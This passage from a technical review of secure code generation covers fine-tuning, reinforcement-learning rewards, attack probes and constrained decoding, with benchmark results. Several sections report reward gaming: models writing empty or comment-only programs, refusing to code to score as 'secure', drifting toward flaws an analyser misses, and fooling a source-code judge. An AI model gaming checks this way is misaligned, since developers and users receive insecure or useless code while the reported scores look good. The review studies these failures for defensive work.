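Memorisation doesn't explain the gains, although the model had trained on solutions to the same problems. When Fithian and colleagues trained it on half of HumanEval+ and tested it on the other half, the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts still rose from 88.8% to 95.6%. Raising the original model's temperature brought this share to at most 91.0% on the full benchmark, with a structural distance of 0.175.

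The benefit depends on how repetitive the model was initially. Across nine models, the original structural distance explained 65% of the variation in the gains. The six most repetitive models gained between 2.8 and 21.5 points, while models that already wrote varied programs did not benefit.

A developer who generates only one program would be slightly worse off with DRY-SFT. It benefits developers who generate several programs and can tell which one is good, as in the theory of learners that return several answers.

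DRY-SFT does not filter the solutions. When Fithian and colleagues added a filter, the share of first programs that worked rose by one to two points, and the results over 100 attempts barely changed except on DS-1000, where they improved by 3.2 points. Leaving out the filter would be riskier for security. If the first solution to the database lookup is a parameterised query, string joining satisfies a request for a different approach, even though it can allow SQL injection.

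### Whether the variety survives later training

After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through several more stages of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety remained after each stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release the intermediate versions. For each prompt in 15 tasks, three of which involve code, they generated 16 answers, converted them into vectors and averaged the distances between the vectors.

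The Think version trained first on 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models. The Instruct version started from the resulting model, which had already lost variety, and trained on 2.2 million examples from more varied sources. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
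| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The broader data restored some of the variety, but most of that advantage disappeared during DPO. The two versions differ in more than the number of teachers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that number. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using several teachers, but expect that changing the data alone may not raise the final level of variety. Someone who fine-tunes a model on varied secure programs should therefore measure variety again after the last stage of training.

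Part of the loss of variety is harmless, because a model's programs also become less varied when it stops writing broken ones. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct programs, less than 10% of the drop remained on HumanEval and 38% on MBPP. Even so, the Instruct version solved more HumanEval problems at least once in 16 attempts (98.2%, against 95.7% for Think), although Think was correct more often on the first attempt (87.7% against 81.2%).

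### Errors in the filter

Gureja and colleagues had programmers write new tests for 300 Python programs that had already been checked with model-written tests. Of the programs that had failed the model-written tests, 49% passed the tests written by junior programmers. Reviewers considered only 21% of the model-written test suites both correct and complete.

When tests are this unreliable, stricter filtering can hurt the trained model. Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one improved the model by three points, but requiring three or four made it worse, partly because the filter then removed more of the hard problems. Keeping programs that passed 60% to 80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring 100%. This lower threshold isn't suitable for security tests, because a program that blocks four out of five attacks is still vulnerable to the fifth.

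False rejections can also bring back the problem that several references are meant to solve. If the tests can't run the ORM version, the filter discards every solution of that kind, and training makes such solutions less likely, just as it does with a single reference.

False acceptances are worse for security. Suppose half of a model's working programs are insecure and the filter is CodeQL, which missed 66% of insecure programs and flagged 18% of secure ones in Le and colleagues' comparison. The share of insecure programs among those that pass is

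0.66 / (0.66 + 0.82) ≈ 45%

so the filter has removed very little of the danger.

Selecting for variety can increase the share of insecure programs in the training set. If 100 programs pass the tests, 97 might use parameterised queries while the other three each have a different unusual flaw that the tests missed. Training on all 100 would include 3% insecure programs. Training on one program of each kind would include 75%, because three of the four kinds are insecure. Small groups therefore deserve a closer look before training.

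### Adding security reasoning to the reference

SecPI, the method from Wang and colleagues, keeps one program per task and adds an explanation of how to arrive at it. It is for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Training has three steps:

1. A language model searches a general coding dataset for tasks where a vulnerability could arise. This gave 1,327 Python problems.
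2. A teacher model solves each problem under a special prompt. The prompt tells it to list the CWEs that might apply, draft the code, and then check and revise the draft.
3. The model being trained learns to produce the teacher's reasoning and code from the ordinary request, without the special prompt.

Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 as the teacher in the main experiments and also tried using a model's own reasoning. Here are the results for QwQ 32B. LiveCodeBench is a set of ordinary programming problems.

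| QwQ 32B | Func-Sec@1 on CWEval | Secure share of working programs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 48.2% | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| General security reminder | 54.1% | 66.1% | 57.6% |
| Special prompt, no training | 60.7% | 77.6% | 59.4% |
| Trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 62.2% | 87.5% | 52.6% |
| Trained on its own reasoning | 56.8% | 74.9% | 55.8% |

The special prompt alone gives most of the gain in Func-Sec@1. Training mainly removes the need for that prompt, which is useful because most developers wouldn't include it. However, dividing the first column by the second implies that the share of CWEval programs that worked fell from about 84% to 71% after training on R1's reasoning. On BaxBench, Func-Sec@1 rose from 18.4% to 22.0%, with both versions first trained on the benchmark's format. The three other models that Wang and colleagues trained gained seven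 to eight points on CWEval.

All the training problems were in Python, but Func-Sec@1 also rose on the C, C++, JavaScript and Go tasks, by 4.5 to 14 points across the four models.

The benefit also seems to have carried over to other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues used QwQ 32B to test the transfer from injection to memory safety mentioned earlier, as well as the reverse. They excluded training problems that also involved a weakness from the test group. Performance improved in both directions, but the size of the improvement is unclear. The abstract reports a 9.9-point gain in Func-Sec@1 on memory safety, while the table reports 8.9. The table also lists joint scores higher than the secure share of working programs, which is impossible, so its two rows may be swapped.

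Prompting the teacher with the exact CWEs that applied produced the best code, but training on the resulting reasoning worked much less well. Wang and colleagues think this is because the teacher then treats the weaknesses as given and never shows how to find them. Training on contest problems, where security rarely matters, slightly lowered Func-Sec@1 to 45.9%.

SecPI suggests that a model can learn more from a single program when it also sees the reasoning behind it. The paper does not test whether the model would learn even more from several programs. Wang and colleagues also didn't use tests to filter the teacher's programs, which they leave to future work.

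### Several secure programs for one request

No published experiment seems to have compared training on one secure reference per request with training on several, and then run security tests on the results. The closest is a baseline in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*. It samples ten programs per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B, keeps those judged both safe and correct, and fine-tunes the model on up to 1,000 of them for each CWE.

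The results were poor. On 70 tasks where path traversal could arise, vulnerable programs fell from 23 to 18, but correct ones also fell, from 51 to 37. On 51 tasks involving cross-site scripting, vulnerable programs rose from 28 to 36 and correct ones fell from 46 to 37. CodeQL checked security and GPT-4.1 checked correctness, so some programs were probably misclassified. No version was trained on one program per prompt for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the extra programs helped or hurt.

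The other diversity experiments above measured whether programs worked but did not test them against attacks. A model that can write five correct programs to sort a list may still have only one safe way to build a query, or no safe way at all.

Sampling is also likely to miss techniques that the model rarely uses. If a technique appears in one of every 1,000 programs, 100 samples have only about a 10% chance of including it. Stronger teachers or human programmers can fill some of these gaps, but not all. On more than half of LSCBench's tasks, none of the six models tested succeeded. A filtered dataset would contain no programs for these tasks, where models most need help, unless someone wrote them by hand.

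## Rewarding any program that passes functional and security checks

Filtering a model's programs before fine-tuning applies the checks only once, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) applies them throughout training, because the model keeps writing new programs as its probabilities change. RL needs requests and a way to check the model's programs, but no reference programs.

### Why every accepted program can gain

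Let *r*ᵢ be 1 if program *i* passes both the functional and the security tests, and 0 otherwise. Training tries to raise the expected reward, which here is the chance that the model writes an acceptable program:

*J* = Σᵢ πᵢ *r*ᵢ

In the lookup example, the parameterised query and the ORM version pass, so *J* is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

As before, each program has a score *z*ᵢ that determines its probability. A small increase in *z*ᵢ raises πᵢ at a rate of πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and lowers every other πⱼ at a rate of πᵢπⱼ. The effect on *J* is therefore

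πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)*r*ᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ πᵢπⱼ*r*ⱼ = πᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *J*)

A program's score rises if its reward is above the model's average and falls if it is below.

| Program | Probability before | Reward | Change in score | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised query | 0.20 | 1 | +0.08 | 0.22 |
| Object-relational mapper | 0.40 | 1 | +0.16 | 0.47 |
| String joining | 0.40 | 0 | −0.24 | 0.31 |

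Both secure programs become more likely, whereas fine-tuning on the parameterised query alone made the ORM version less likely. The changes are exactly *J* = 0.6 times those from fine-tuning on every program that passes. So the first RL step points in the same direction as filtered fine-tuning but gets smaller as acceptable programs get rarer.

RL also favours whichever secure program the model is already more likely to write. The ORM version is twice as likely as the parameterised query before the step and slightly more than twice as likely after it. Over many steps, one technique can displace the other, even though both earn the same reward.

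The result depends on the check. If it accepts only the parameterised query, *J* is 0.2 and the changes are +0.16, −0.08 and −0.08. These are one fifth of the changes under fine-tuning on a single reference, so RL with an overly narrow check also penalises the ORM version. If the check can't detect SQL injection, all three programs get a reward of 1 and nothing changes.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

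Nobody can add up the rewards of every program a real model might write, so training estimates *J* from samples. Most of the recent systems use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works like this:

1. The model writes a group of programs for one request, for example eight.
2. The checks give each program a reward *r*ᵢ.
3. The software computes each program's advantage, (*r*ᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation), from the rewards in the group.
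4. Training raises the probability of every token in programs with a positive advantage and lowers it for programs with a negative one. A cap limits how far one update can go, and usually a small penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

Suppose five of the eight programs pass. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each passing program has an advantage of +0.77 and each failing one −1.29. These advantages don't depend on whether the five passing programs resemble one another.

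An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which is simpler, but if all eight programs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When 1% of a model's programs pass, this happens in about 92% of groups (0.99⁸).

### Unit tests and an analyser as the reward

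ReaL, the method of Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combines unit tests with static analysis:

*r* = α *r*_quality + (1 − α) *r*_function

Here *r*_function is the share of unit tests the program passes, *r*_quality is 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and α sets the balance between the two. A program that doesn't run gets a reward of −1.

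Yao and colleagues wrote the analyser themselves, and it covers 18 CWEs. For SQL injection, it looks for any path that user input can take to a database call without a safeguard such as a placeholder. They designed it to miss as few vulnerabilities as possible, accepting more false alarms than other tools produce.

In early experiments, they rewarded programs only for a clean analysis, and the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder with PPO on SafeSQL, a set of database query tasks, and SecCodePLT+, an extension of the SecCodePLT benchmark. Dai and colleagues use the same name for a different extension.

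| Training (7B model) | SecCodePLT+: works | Passes analyser | Both | SafeSQL: works | Passes analyser | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| SFT on secure references | 86.6% | 51.2% | 46.3% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 72.9% |
| RL, unit tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| RL, analyser only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
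| RL, both | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

On SafeSQL, the untrained model usually wrote queries that passed the analyser, but after training on unit tests alone it almost never did. Unit tests reward secure and insecure queries equally, so the model can drift towards insecure ones if they happen to pass the tests slightly more often.

The comparison with SFT is less certain, because the same analyser supplied the reward and graded the result. In another experiment, they replaced the analyser's reward with security tests, and the joint score on SecCodePLT+ was only 31.7%. The analyser still did the grading, so the low score doesn't show that tests make a worse reward.

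A reward can also measure similarity to a reference program, but this again penalizes correct programs that differ from the reference. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, testing only whether the code worked. For Qwen2.5-Coder, rewarding passed tests raised the HumanEval score from 88.4% to 91.5%, while rewarding similarity lowered it to 86.6%. Rewarding similarity did help on some other benchmarks and models.

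### Teaching the rules first

RL can only reinforce what a model already sometimes writes. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) therefore teaches security rules before RL begins. It gives a model general safety guidelines and an explanation of the weaknesses that a request might cause, and the model writes eight answers with reasoning. For a request to load a YAML file, for example, the reasoning should mention input validation and recommend `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`. If any answers pass the relevant checks, one of them goes into the fine-tuning data.

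GRPO training then uses about 143,000 requests of four kinds. Amazon's CodeGuru analyser checks the answers to requests that tend to produce vulnerable code, and unit tests check the answers to ordinary coding problems. Language models judge whether an answer helps an attacker and whether the model being trained has refused a harmless question.

Here, too, the model discovered that writing no code is always "secure". Liu and colleagues responded by giving 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for vulnerable code. On a request where the model writes secure code less than 80% of the time, refusing still earns more on average than trying. This could have made the model timid, but the other kinds of request give no credit for needless refusals, and the trained model refused less than before. These are the results for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters:

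| Measure | Before | After rule learning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec: CodeQL finds no flaw | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CyberSecEval: CodeGuru finds no flaw | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CWEval, Python: works and is secure | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| HumanEval+: works | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| XSCode: harmless request answered with secure code | 83.9% | 84.7% | 97.3% |

RL greatly improved the analysers' verdicts but left the joint score on CWEval unchanged. That part of CWEval has only 25 tasks, so a modest gain could easily have gone undetected. The reward may also be responsible, because unit tests and CodeGuru score separate sets of requests and no single program has to satisfy both.

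In a preliminary experiment, RL without rule learning was ineffective because the original model's security reasoning wasn't good enough. In a competition version with an 8-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found that rule learning, which came before RL, doubled the model's safety against teams trying to break it, and that RL then multiplied it by a further 1.2.

### A learned vulnerability detector

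Analysers cover a fixed list of weaknesses, and some need code that compiles. SecCoderX replaces the analyser with a language model trained to detect vulnerabilities. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) built this detector from Qwen3-8B, using labelled vulnerable and fixed code and examples of GPT-4.1's reasoning. They also used a large model to turn vulnerable code into 24,000 realistic requests covering 24 CWEs. Each request is labelled with the CWE it is likely to cause, so the detector only has to check for that one.

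On average across four detection benchmarks, the detector caught 81% of the vulnerable programs, and 59% of its warnings were right. Its combined score was slightly better than GPT-4.1's, but the false warnings still make the reward noisy.

The requests have no unit tests. To discourage broken code, SecCoderX compares each new program with the answer the model gave before training. It uses two measures: the number of lines, and *s*, the similarity of the two syntax trees on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is

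*r* = *f* + *v* + *l* + *v* · *l* · (1 + *s*)

where *f* is 1 for correct formatting and *v* is 2 if the detector finds the program secure and 0 if not. The length term *l* is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old answer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise.

If the old answer used string joining, repeating it scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. An empty program scores −3. A parameterised query with a similarity of 0.9 scores 7.8, and an ORM version with a similarity of 0.3 scores 6.6. Both secure programs score far higher than string joining, but once the model stops using it, the ORM version falls below the group's average and becomes less likely. A secure program more than 50% longer than the old answer scores at most −3, which is worse than leaving the flaw in place. For a four-line function, this rules out any fix that adds more than two lines.

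Wu and colleagues report an Effective Safety Rate (ESR), which weights each secure program by how well it works:

ESR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ · secureᵢ

In this formula, *f*ᵢ is a functional score from 0 to 1, and secureᵢ is 1 if program *i* passes the security check. A secure program that passes half its tests therefore counts as half a success. The table shows the average ESR on CyberSecEval and CWEval.

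| Model | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% | 17.2% | 11.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% | 19.5% | 13.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% | 20.2% | 20.5% | 35.8% |

The two earlier methods lowered the original models' ESR by 14% to 54%, mostly because the code worked less often, while SecCoderX raised it by about 10%. On CyberSecEval, a language model judged whether the code worked. On CWEval alone, which has real tests, SecCoderX raised the smaller Qwen model's score by 3.9 points and the larger one's by 1.4, but lowered CodeLlama's by 0.9. The evidence on ProSec is also mixed, since Liu and colleagues found that it raised their 14B model's score on the Python part of CWEval from 48% to 56%, more than their own method did.

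Removing the similarity term from the reward lowered functional scores by 5.6 points but raised safety by 2.0 and ESR by 0.5. That fits the concern that the term penalises secure programs with a different structure, although the gain in ESR is tiny.

### Rewarding individual tokens

A single reward for a whole program gives no indication of which tokens made it secure. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, assign credit more precisely with a method called SRCode. A stronger "teacher" model reads each program and marks the tokens that make up its defences. If *T* is the set of marked tokens and *L* the program's length, token *t* receives

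*r*(*t*) = *r*_orig(*t*) + α · [*t* in *T*] + *r*_global/*L*

The first term comes from an ordinary reward model, and the bracket is 1 if the teacher marked the token and 0 if not. The last term applies only if the teacher finds a vulnerability. It is a penalty based on the number and severity of the flaws, and it is spread evenly over the program.

SafeCoder's masks also focus on the tokens that matter for security, but they come from a given pair of vulnerable and fixed programs. SRCode marks tokens in the program the model wrote, so it can reward whichever defence the model chose. However, the bonus might encourage unnecessary checks, because each marked token receives a larger reward.

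The training data, PrimeVul+, starts from 3,289 vulnerable samples in the PrimeVul dataset. DeepSeek-R1 repaired them, and CodeQL and manual spot checks screened the repairs. Quan and colleagues turned the results into 2,500 tasks. The model first learns to find and repair vulnerabilities by SFT and then learns to write secure code by RL with PPO. They tested each part of the method on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

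| Training | CWEval, C and C++: works and is secure | CodeLMSec: secure | CyberSecEval: secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| SFT | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| SFT, then RL without token rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| SFT, then RL with token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

RL without token rewards did slightly worse than SFT alone on all three benchmarks. But CWEval has only 52 C and C++ tasks, and this loss is equivalent to one of them. The best model's gain over the original is equivalent to five. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by the teacher's knowledge of security.

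### FALCON: judging what a program does under attack

The security part of each reward above comes from reading the source code. FALCON, which Le and colleagues introduced in October 2026, instead runs the program while attacking it. A security test normally combines finding a hostile input with deciding whether the result is harmful, but FALCON separates these two jobs.

A language model acts as the attacker. It reads the task and the program and writes short scripts called probes, usually five to ten per function. A probe calls the function with hostile input or in a hostile environment. For a function that reads files from one directory, a probe might plant a file containing a distinctive string outside that directory, then request it with a path such as `../secret.txt`. The probe records what happens but contains no expected result or verdict.

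Attackers sometimes produce false evidence. A probe might replace the function it is meant to test, or read the secret file itself and then report a leak. FALCON checks for this in two stages:

- Before a probe runs, nine rules reject it if, for example, it redefines the target function or performs the dangerous operation itself.
- Afterwards, three rules use the record of function calls to confirm that the probe reached the target and that the target caused the reported event.

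In runs on SusVibes, these rules rejected 11.4% of 24,515 probes. Most of these had passed the first stage, so reading the script alone would have missed them.

The remaining probes produce traces that record inputs, return values, errors and side effects. The verifier first checks each trace for crashes caused by memory errors, then applies 21 fixed detectors, which Le and colleagues derived from the descriptions of 33 CWEs. If neither step is conclusive, a language model judges the trace without seeing the source code.

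The detectors don't depend on how a program is written. The SQL injection detector checks whether the hostile text appears inside the query string instead of in a separate parameter. It should catch string joining and accept the parameterised query, the ORM version and the function that filters in Python. The detector for weak encryption keys checks the size of the key the program produced, so it can accept a 4,096-bit RSA key and reject a 1,536-bit one, whichever library made them.

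Le and colleagues measured the verifier's accuracy by running CWEval's own hostile and ordinary inputs and comparing its verdicts with the known results:

| Method | Accuracy | Insecure cases missed | Secure cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash check and detectors | 97.5% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| The same, with GPT-5-mini for unresolved traces | 98.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.2 reading every trace | 88.0% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
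| GPT-5.2 reading source code | 61.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% |
| CodeQL | 56.7% | 66.4% | 17.9% |

The same model was far more accurate with a trace than with source code. A trace shows what happened in one run, whereas someone reading source code has to consider everything that could happen.

The comparison favors FALCON, though, because CWEval supplied the attacks, while CodeQL had to find the flaws without them. In practice, the attacker also has to come up with a successful probe, so a "secure" verdict means only that none of the probes succeeded. When GPT-5.4 attacked code it had written itself, one probe per task exposed a violation in 20% of tasks, and 10 to 20 probes did so in 40%. A smaller attacker, GPT-OSS-20B, levelled off at 17%.

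### Repairing programs with FALCON

Before using a check as a reward, a developer can run a small experiment to see whether it improves code at all. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write programs for CWEval and revise them over five rounds. They compared four kinds of feedback, none of which had access to CWEval's own tests.

| Feedback | Change in share the feedback considers secure | Change in Func-Sec@1 on the hidden tests |
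|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model reading source code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Attacker writing tests with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

FALCON raised Func-Sec@1 from 61.3% to 86.6%, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. The source-code judge approved more and more programs while results on the hidden tests did not improve. The coding model had evidently learned what the judge would approve. When the attacker also had to state the correct result, it sometimes gave a wrong one, and the coding model may have broken good programs to match it.

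The gains were smaller in large codebases. On SusVibes, FALCON raised GPT-5.4's share of secure working programs from 20.3% to 25.3%, averaged over three agents. The three other models gained 3 to 5 points. Successful attacks are presumably harder to find in large codebases than in CWEval's short programs.

### FALCON as a reward, and reward over-optimisation

For RL, Le and colleagues kept ReaL's setup, with 655 tasks from SecCodePLT+ for training and 164 for testing, but changed the security half of the reward. They used GRPO with eight programs per request and three random seeds. They compared FALCON with ReaL's analyser and with SecCodePRM, a model trained to score code security. Versions that combined two components used their average as the security reward. The final score came from the benchmark's own functional and security tests, which no security reward used.

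| Security reward | Func-Sec@1, 3B model | Func-Sec@1, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| ReaL's analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM and ReaL | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and ReaL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

All six versions steadily raised their own training reward. But the 3B runs with ReaL's analyser or SecCodePRM alone showed reward over-optimisation, with Func-Sec@1 eventually falling while the reward kept rising.

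A small calculation shows how performance can rise at first and then fall. Suppose that every program passes its unit tests and that security counts for half the reward. The analyser mistakenly flags 18% of secure programs, so the average reward for secure programs is 0.91. Programs with an obvious flaw receive 0.5, and those with a flaw the analyser can't detect receive 1. At the start, 40% of the model's programs are secure, 50% have an obvious flaw and 10% have a flaw the analyser can't detect.

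The average reward is 0.71 at first. Secure programs and programs with hidden flaws both score above it, so both become more common. Once the obvious flaws are gone, the shares might be 80% secure and 20% with hidden flaws, which raises the average to 0.93. Secure programs now score below the average, so training replaces them with programs whose flaws the analyser can't detect, while the average reward keeps rising.

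Averaging two flawed rewards didn't help, perhaps because both are based on source code and miss some of the same things. Combining either one with FALCON did help. FALCON penalises some flaws that the source-based reward misses, and that reward may cover weaknesses that FALCON's probes never trigger.

### Costs and early signs of failure

**Sparse reward.** A model learns nothing from requests on which it always fails, and for hard tasks these can be the majority. To check for this before training, a developer can sample several programs for each request and count the requests where some pass and some fail. During training, the developer can track the share of requests with mixed scores. Liu and colleagues use that share to decide how many requests to try next. If they want 64 requests with mixed scores and half of the last batch had them, they try 128. Their method took 611 seconds per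 training step, compared with 694 for an existing method that samples repeatedly until it has enough.

Partial credit makes rewards less sparse but can distort them. In Le and colleagues' reward, an insecure program that passes all its unit tests earns 0.5, and so does a secure program that passes none. Multiplying the functional and security scores would remove this credit, but there would then be more groups in which every program scores zero.

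**Dependence on the starting model.** The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder had a lower joint score on SecCodePLT+ with ReaL (39.6%) than with SFT (45.7%). Yao and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. A model whose sampled programs nearly all fail probably needs supervised training before RL, as in the Karel experiment.

A model can become over-defensive, avoiding penalties by refusing, deleting the risky feature or adding so many checks that the program rejects valid input. A lookup that rejects `O'Brien` is harder to notice than an empty program. Warning signs include shorter programs, more refusals of harmless requests and lower functional scores on the security tasks themselves.

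False alarms make the problem worse because they repeatedly penalise good code. Le and colleagues therefore leave the language-model judge out of the reward and withhold the security reward only when the crash check or a detector finds a violation. Unresolved traces and programs with no valid probe count as secure.

Checking every generated program can take a lot of computation. Fifty passes over 655 tasks, with eight programs per task, produce about 262,000 programs, and each must be tested with several probes. To save time, Le and colleagues wrote the probes once, before training. The analyser CodeGuru takes so long to start that Liu and colleagues submit many programs together as one project, which lets them check thousands in under a minute. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, running unit tests nearly doubled the training time of some models. A simple static check was up to 50% faster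 and improved three of the four models more than the tests did, though these experiments considered only functional correctness. Timing a few hundred checks before training shows whether the model or the checks will be the bottleneck.

If the probes never change, the model may learn to defend against only those probes. Le and colleagues suggest writing new ones periodically but haven't yet tested this. The best early sign of this problem comes from a second set of attacks, made by a different attacker and never used in the reward. If the training reward rises while the pass rate on the second set stalls, it's time to stop training or improve the check.

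New probes can't make up for a missing detector. The RSA function with predictable random numbers returns the same key every time, and a probe could reveal this by calling it twice. But none of the 21 detectors checks for repeated keys, so the function would still earn the full security reward.

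## Narrowing the choice while the program is being written

Developers often can't change a model's weights, because another company owns the model. They can still narrow its choice of programs by changing the request, blocking certain tokens, making the model revise its drafts, or giving it tools that offer few ways to write insecure code.

None of this affects later requests. If a rule excludes the ORM version of the lookup for one request, the model is still as likely as before to write it for another. Excluding secure programs therefore does harm only when the remaining programs don't do what the user asked.

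### Putting the security requirement in the request

Suppose the specification is "look up a user by name", and the developer adds that the name comes from a visitor, who must not be able to change the query. This is a new specification, and only programs that resist injection can satisfy it.

An instruction such as "write secure code" also changes the specification, but the model still has to work out which attacks matter. BRACE, the method that *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* describes, does this in a separate step:

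1. A language model reads the request and lists a few CWEs that might arise. It sees no code and no benchmark answers.
2. Software discards any number that isn't in the CWE catalogue and looks up the official description and recommended defences for the rest.
3. The coding model receives the original request followed by this text.

The 91.2% safety score reported earlier for BRACE comes from CyberNative, a set of coding tasks in C++, Java and Python. With only a general instruction to write secure code, the same four open models scored 33.9%. The CWEs in the prompt have to suit the task, since random ones gave only 44.2%. The added text can be short, since CWE numbers and names alone gave 88.0%. Too much text was harmful. With 100 CWEs in the prompt, fewer than 40% of the C++ programs were safe.

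Nobody tested whether these programs worked. A small language model fine-tuned for the task assessed their safety, and its results matched human labels for 84% of 142 generated Python programs. Some of the requests can't be met safely as written. One request is to store "This is a long string" in an array of 20 characters, copy it into an array of ten and print the copy. With BRACE, the model shortened the text and copied only the first nine characters, so the program is safe but prints only "This is a".

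When tests checked function and security on the same programs, the gains were much smaller:

| Benchmark and measure | No security instruction | General instruction | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberNative, four open models: judged safe | – | 33.9% | 91.2% |
| CyberNative, six commercial models: judged safe | 21.8% | 84.3% | 95.4% |
| CWEval, six open models: at least one of ten programs works and is secure | 49.7% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
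| BaxBench, Gemma 4 31B: works and is secure | 33.8% | 37.3% | 42.2% |

On BaxBench, the share of programs that worked fell from 65.9% to 62.0%. For the commercial models, which include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, the general instruction alone produced most of the improvement. SecPI, described earlier, trains a model to do a similar analysis without a special prompt.

Naming a security principle may not be specific enough. *SoK*, a June 2026 review of secure code generation, describes a task where a program must keep line breaks out of an HTTP header, because an attacker could use them to add headers. The model followed the usual advice to validate the text, but it checked only that the text was valid UTF-8, which allows line breaks. In the review's own experiment, adding the relevant principles to the prompt raised the secure share of working programs by 12.4 percentage points. But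 fewer programs worked, so the share of all programs that both worked and were secure fell by 1.1 points.

### Blocking tokens during generation

Constrained decoding enforces a rule as each token is chosen. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the basic procedure. At each step, software sets the probability of any token that would break the rule to zero, then picks the next token from the rest.

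Fu, Baker and colleagues applied this idea to security in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024). They call their method constrained beam sampling, although Dai and colleagues refer to it as CodeGuard+, the name of the benchmark published with it. The rules list phrases that a program must or must not contain. For tasks that load YAML files, the code must contain `yaml.safe_load` and not `yaml.load`. The SQL tasks have only forbidden phrases, including `'%s'`, the misquoted placeholder from the first section, and a plus sign followed by the user's variable.

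Suppose the rule for the database lookup forbids ` + name`, and that the model has just written `WHERE name = `. It continues with a quotation mark 70% of the time, which leads to string joining, and with `%s` 30% of the time. After the quotation mark, it would normally write ` + name` 95% of the time and ` + str(name)` 5% of the time. The rule blocks the first of these, so the model always writes the second. The finished programs are then

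- 70% string joining with `str(name)`
- 30% parameterised queries.

Calling `str` on a piece of text returns the same text, so the attack still works despite the rule. If the model instead wrote whole programs and the developer discarded those that broke the rule, string joining would keep a probability of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 and the parameterised query would keep 0.3, so about 90% of the remaining programs would be secure. This example shows how blocking tokens can distort a model's probabilities, an effect noted in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025).

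Constrained beam sampling should be less prone to this problem because it keeps 25 partial programs at once. At each step, it extends them with permitted tokens and also tries inserting tokens from the required phrases. It then groups the results by how much of the required phrases they contain and keeps the most likely ones in each group. It would probably discard a partial program that contains the unlikely ` + str`.

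Lists of phrases can miss insecure code. Python's f-strings insert a variable directly into text, as in `f"... WHERE name = '{name}'"`, and the SQL rules don't forbid them. The rules also exclude secure code:

- `yaml.load(data, Loader=yaml.SafeLoader)` is as safe as `yaml.safe_load(data)`, but it contains the forbidden phrase.
- Array checks must have the form `if (i >= 0 && i < size)`, which excludes a program that returns early when the index is out of range.
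- A ban on ` + column` would exclude the program that sorts users by a column after checking it against a list of permitted names. A placeholder can't replace that program.

In *SoK*, language models listed sufficient defences against each attack and then judged whether generated programs contained them. In 1,100 cases, a working program blocked the attack without a listed defence, and in 287 cases, a working program contained one but was still vulnerable. One of the secure programs extracts files from an archive and checks that each file's final path stays inside the permitted directory, a defence that wasn't listed. The models may have misjudged some programs, but a rule requiring a listed defence would evidently reject a lot of good code.

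Fu and colleagues tested constrained beam sampling on their CodeGuard+ benchmark, which has 91 prompts with unit tests. They checked security with the analysers CodeQL and Sonar. The table compares the results with and without the rules.

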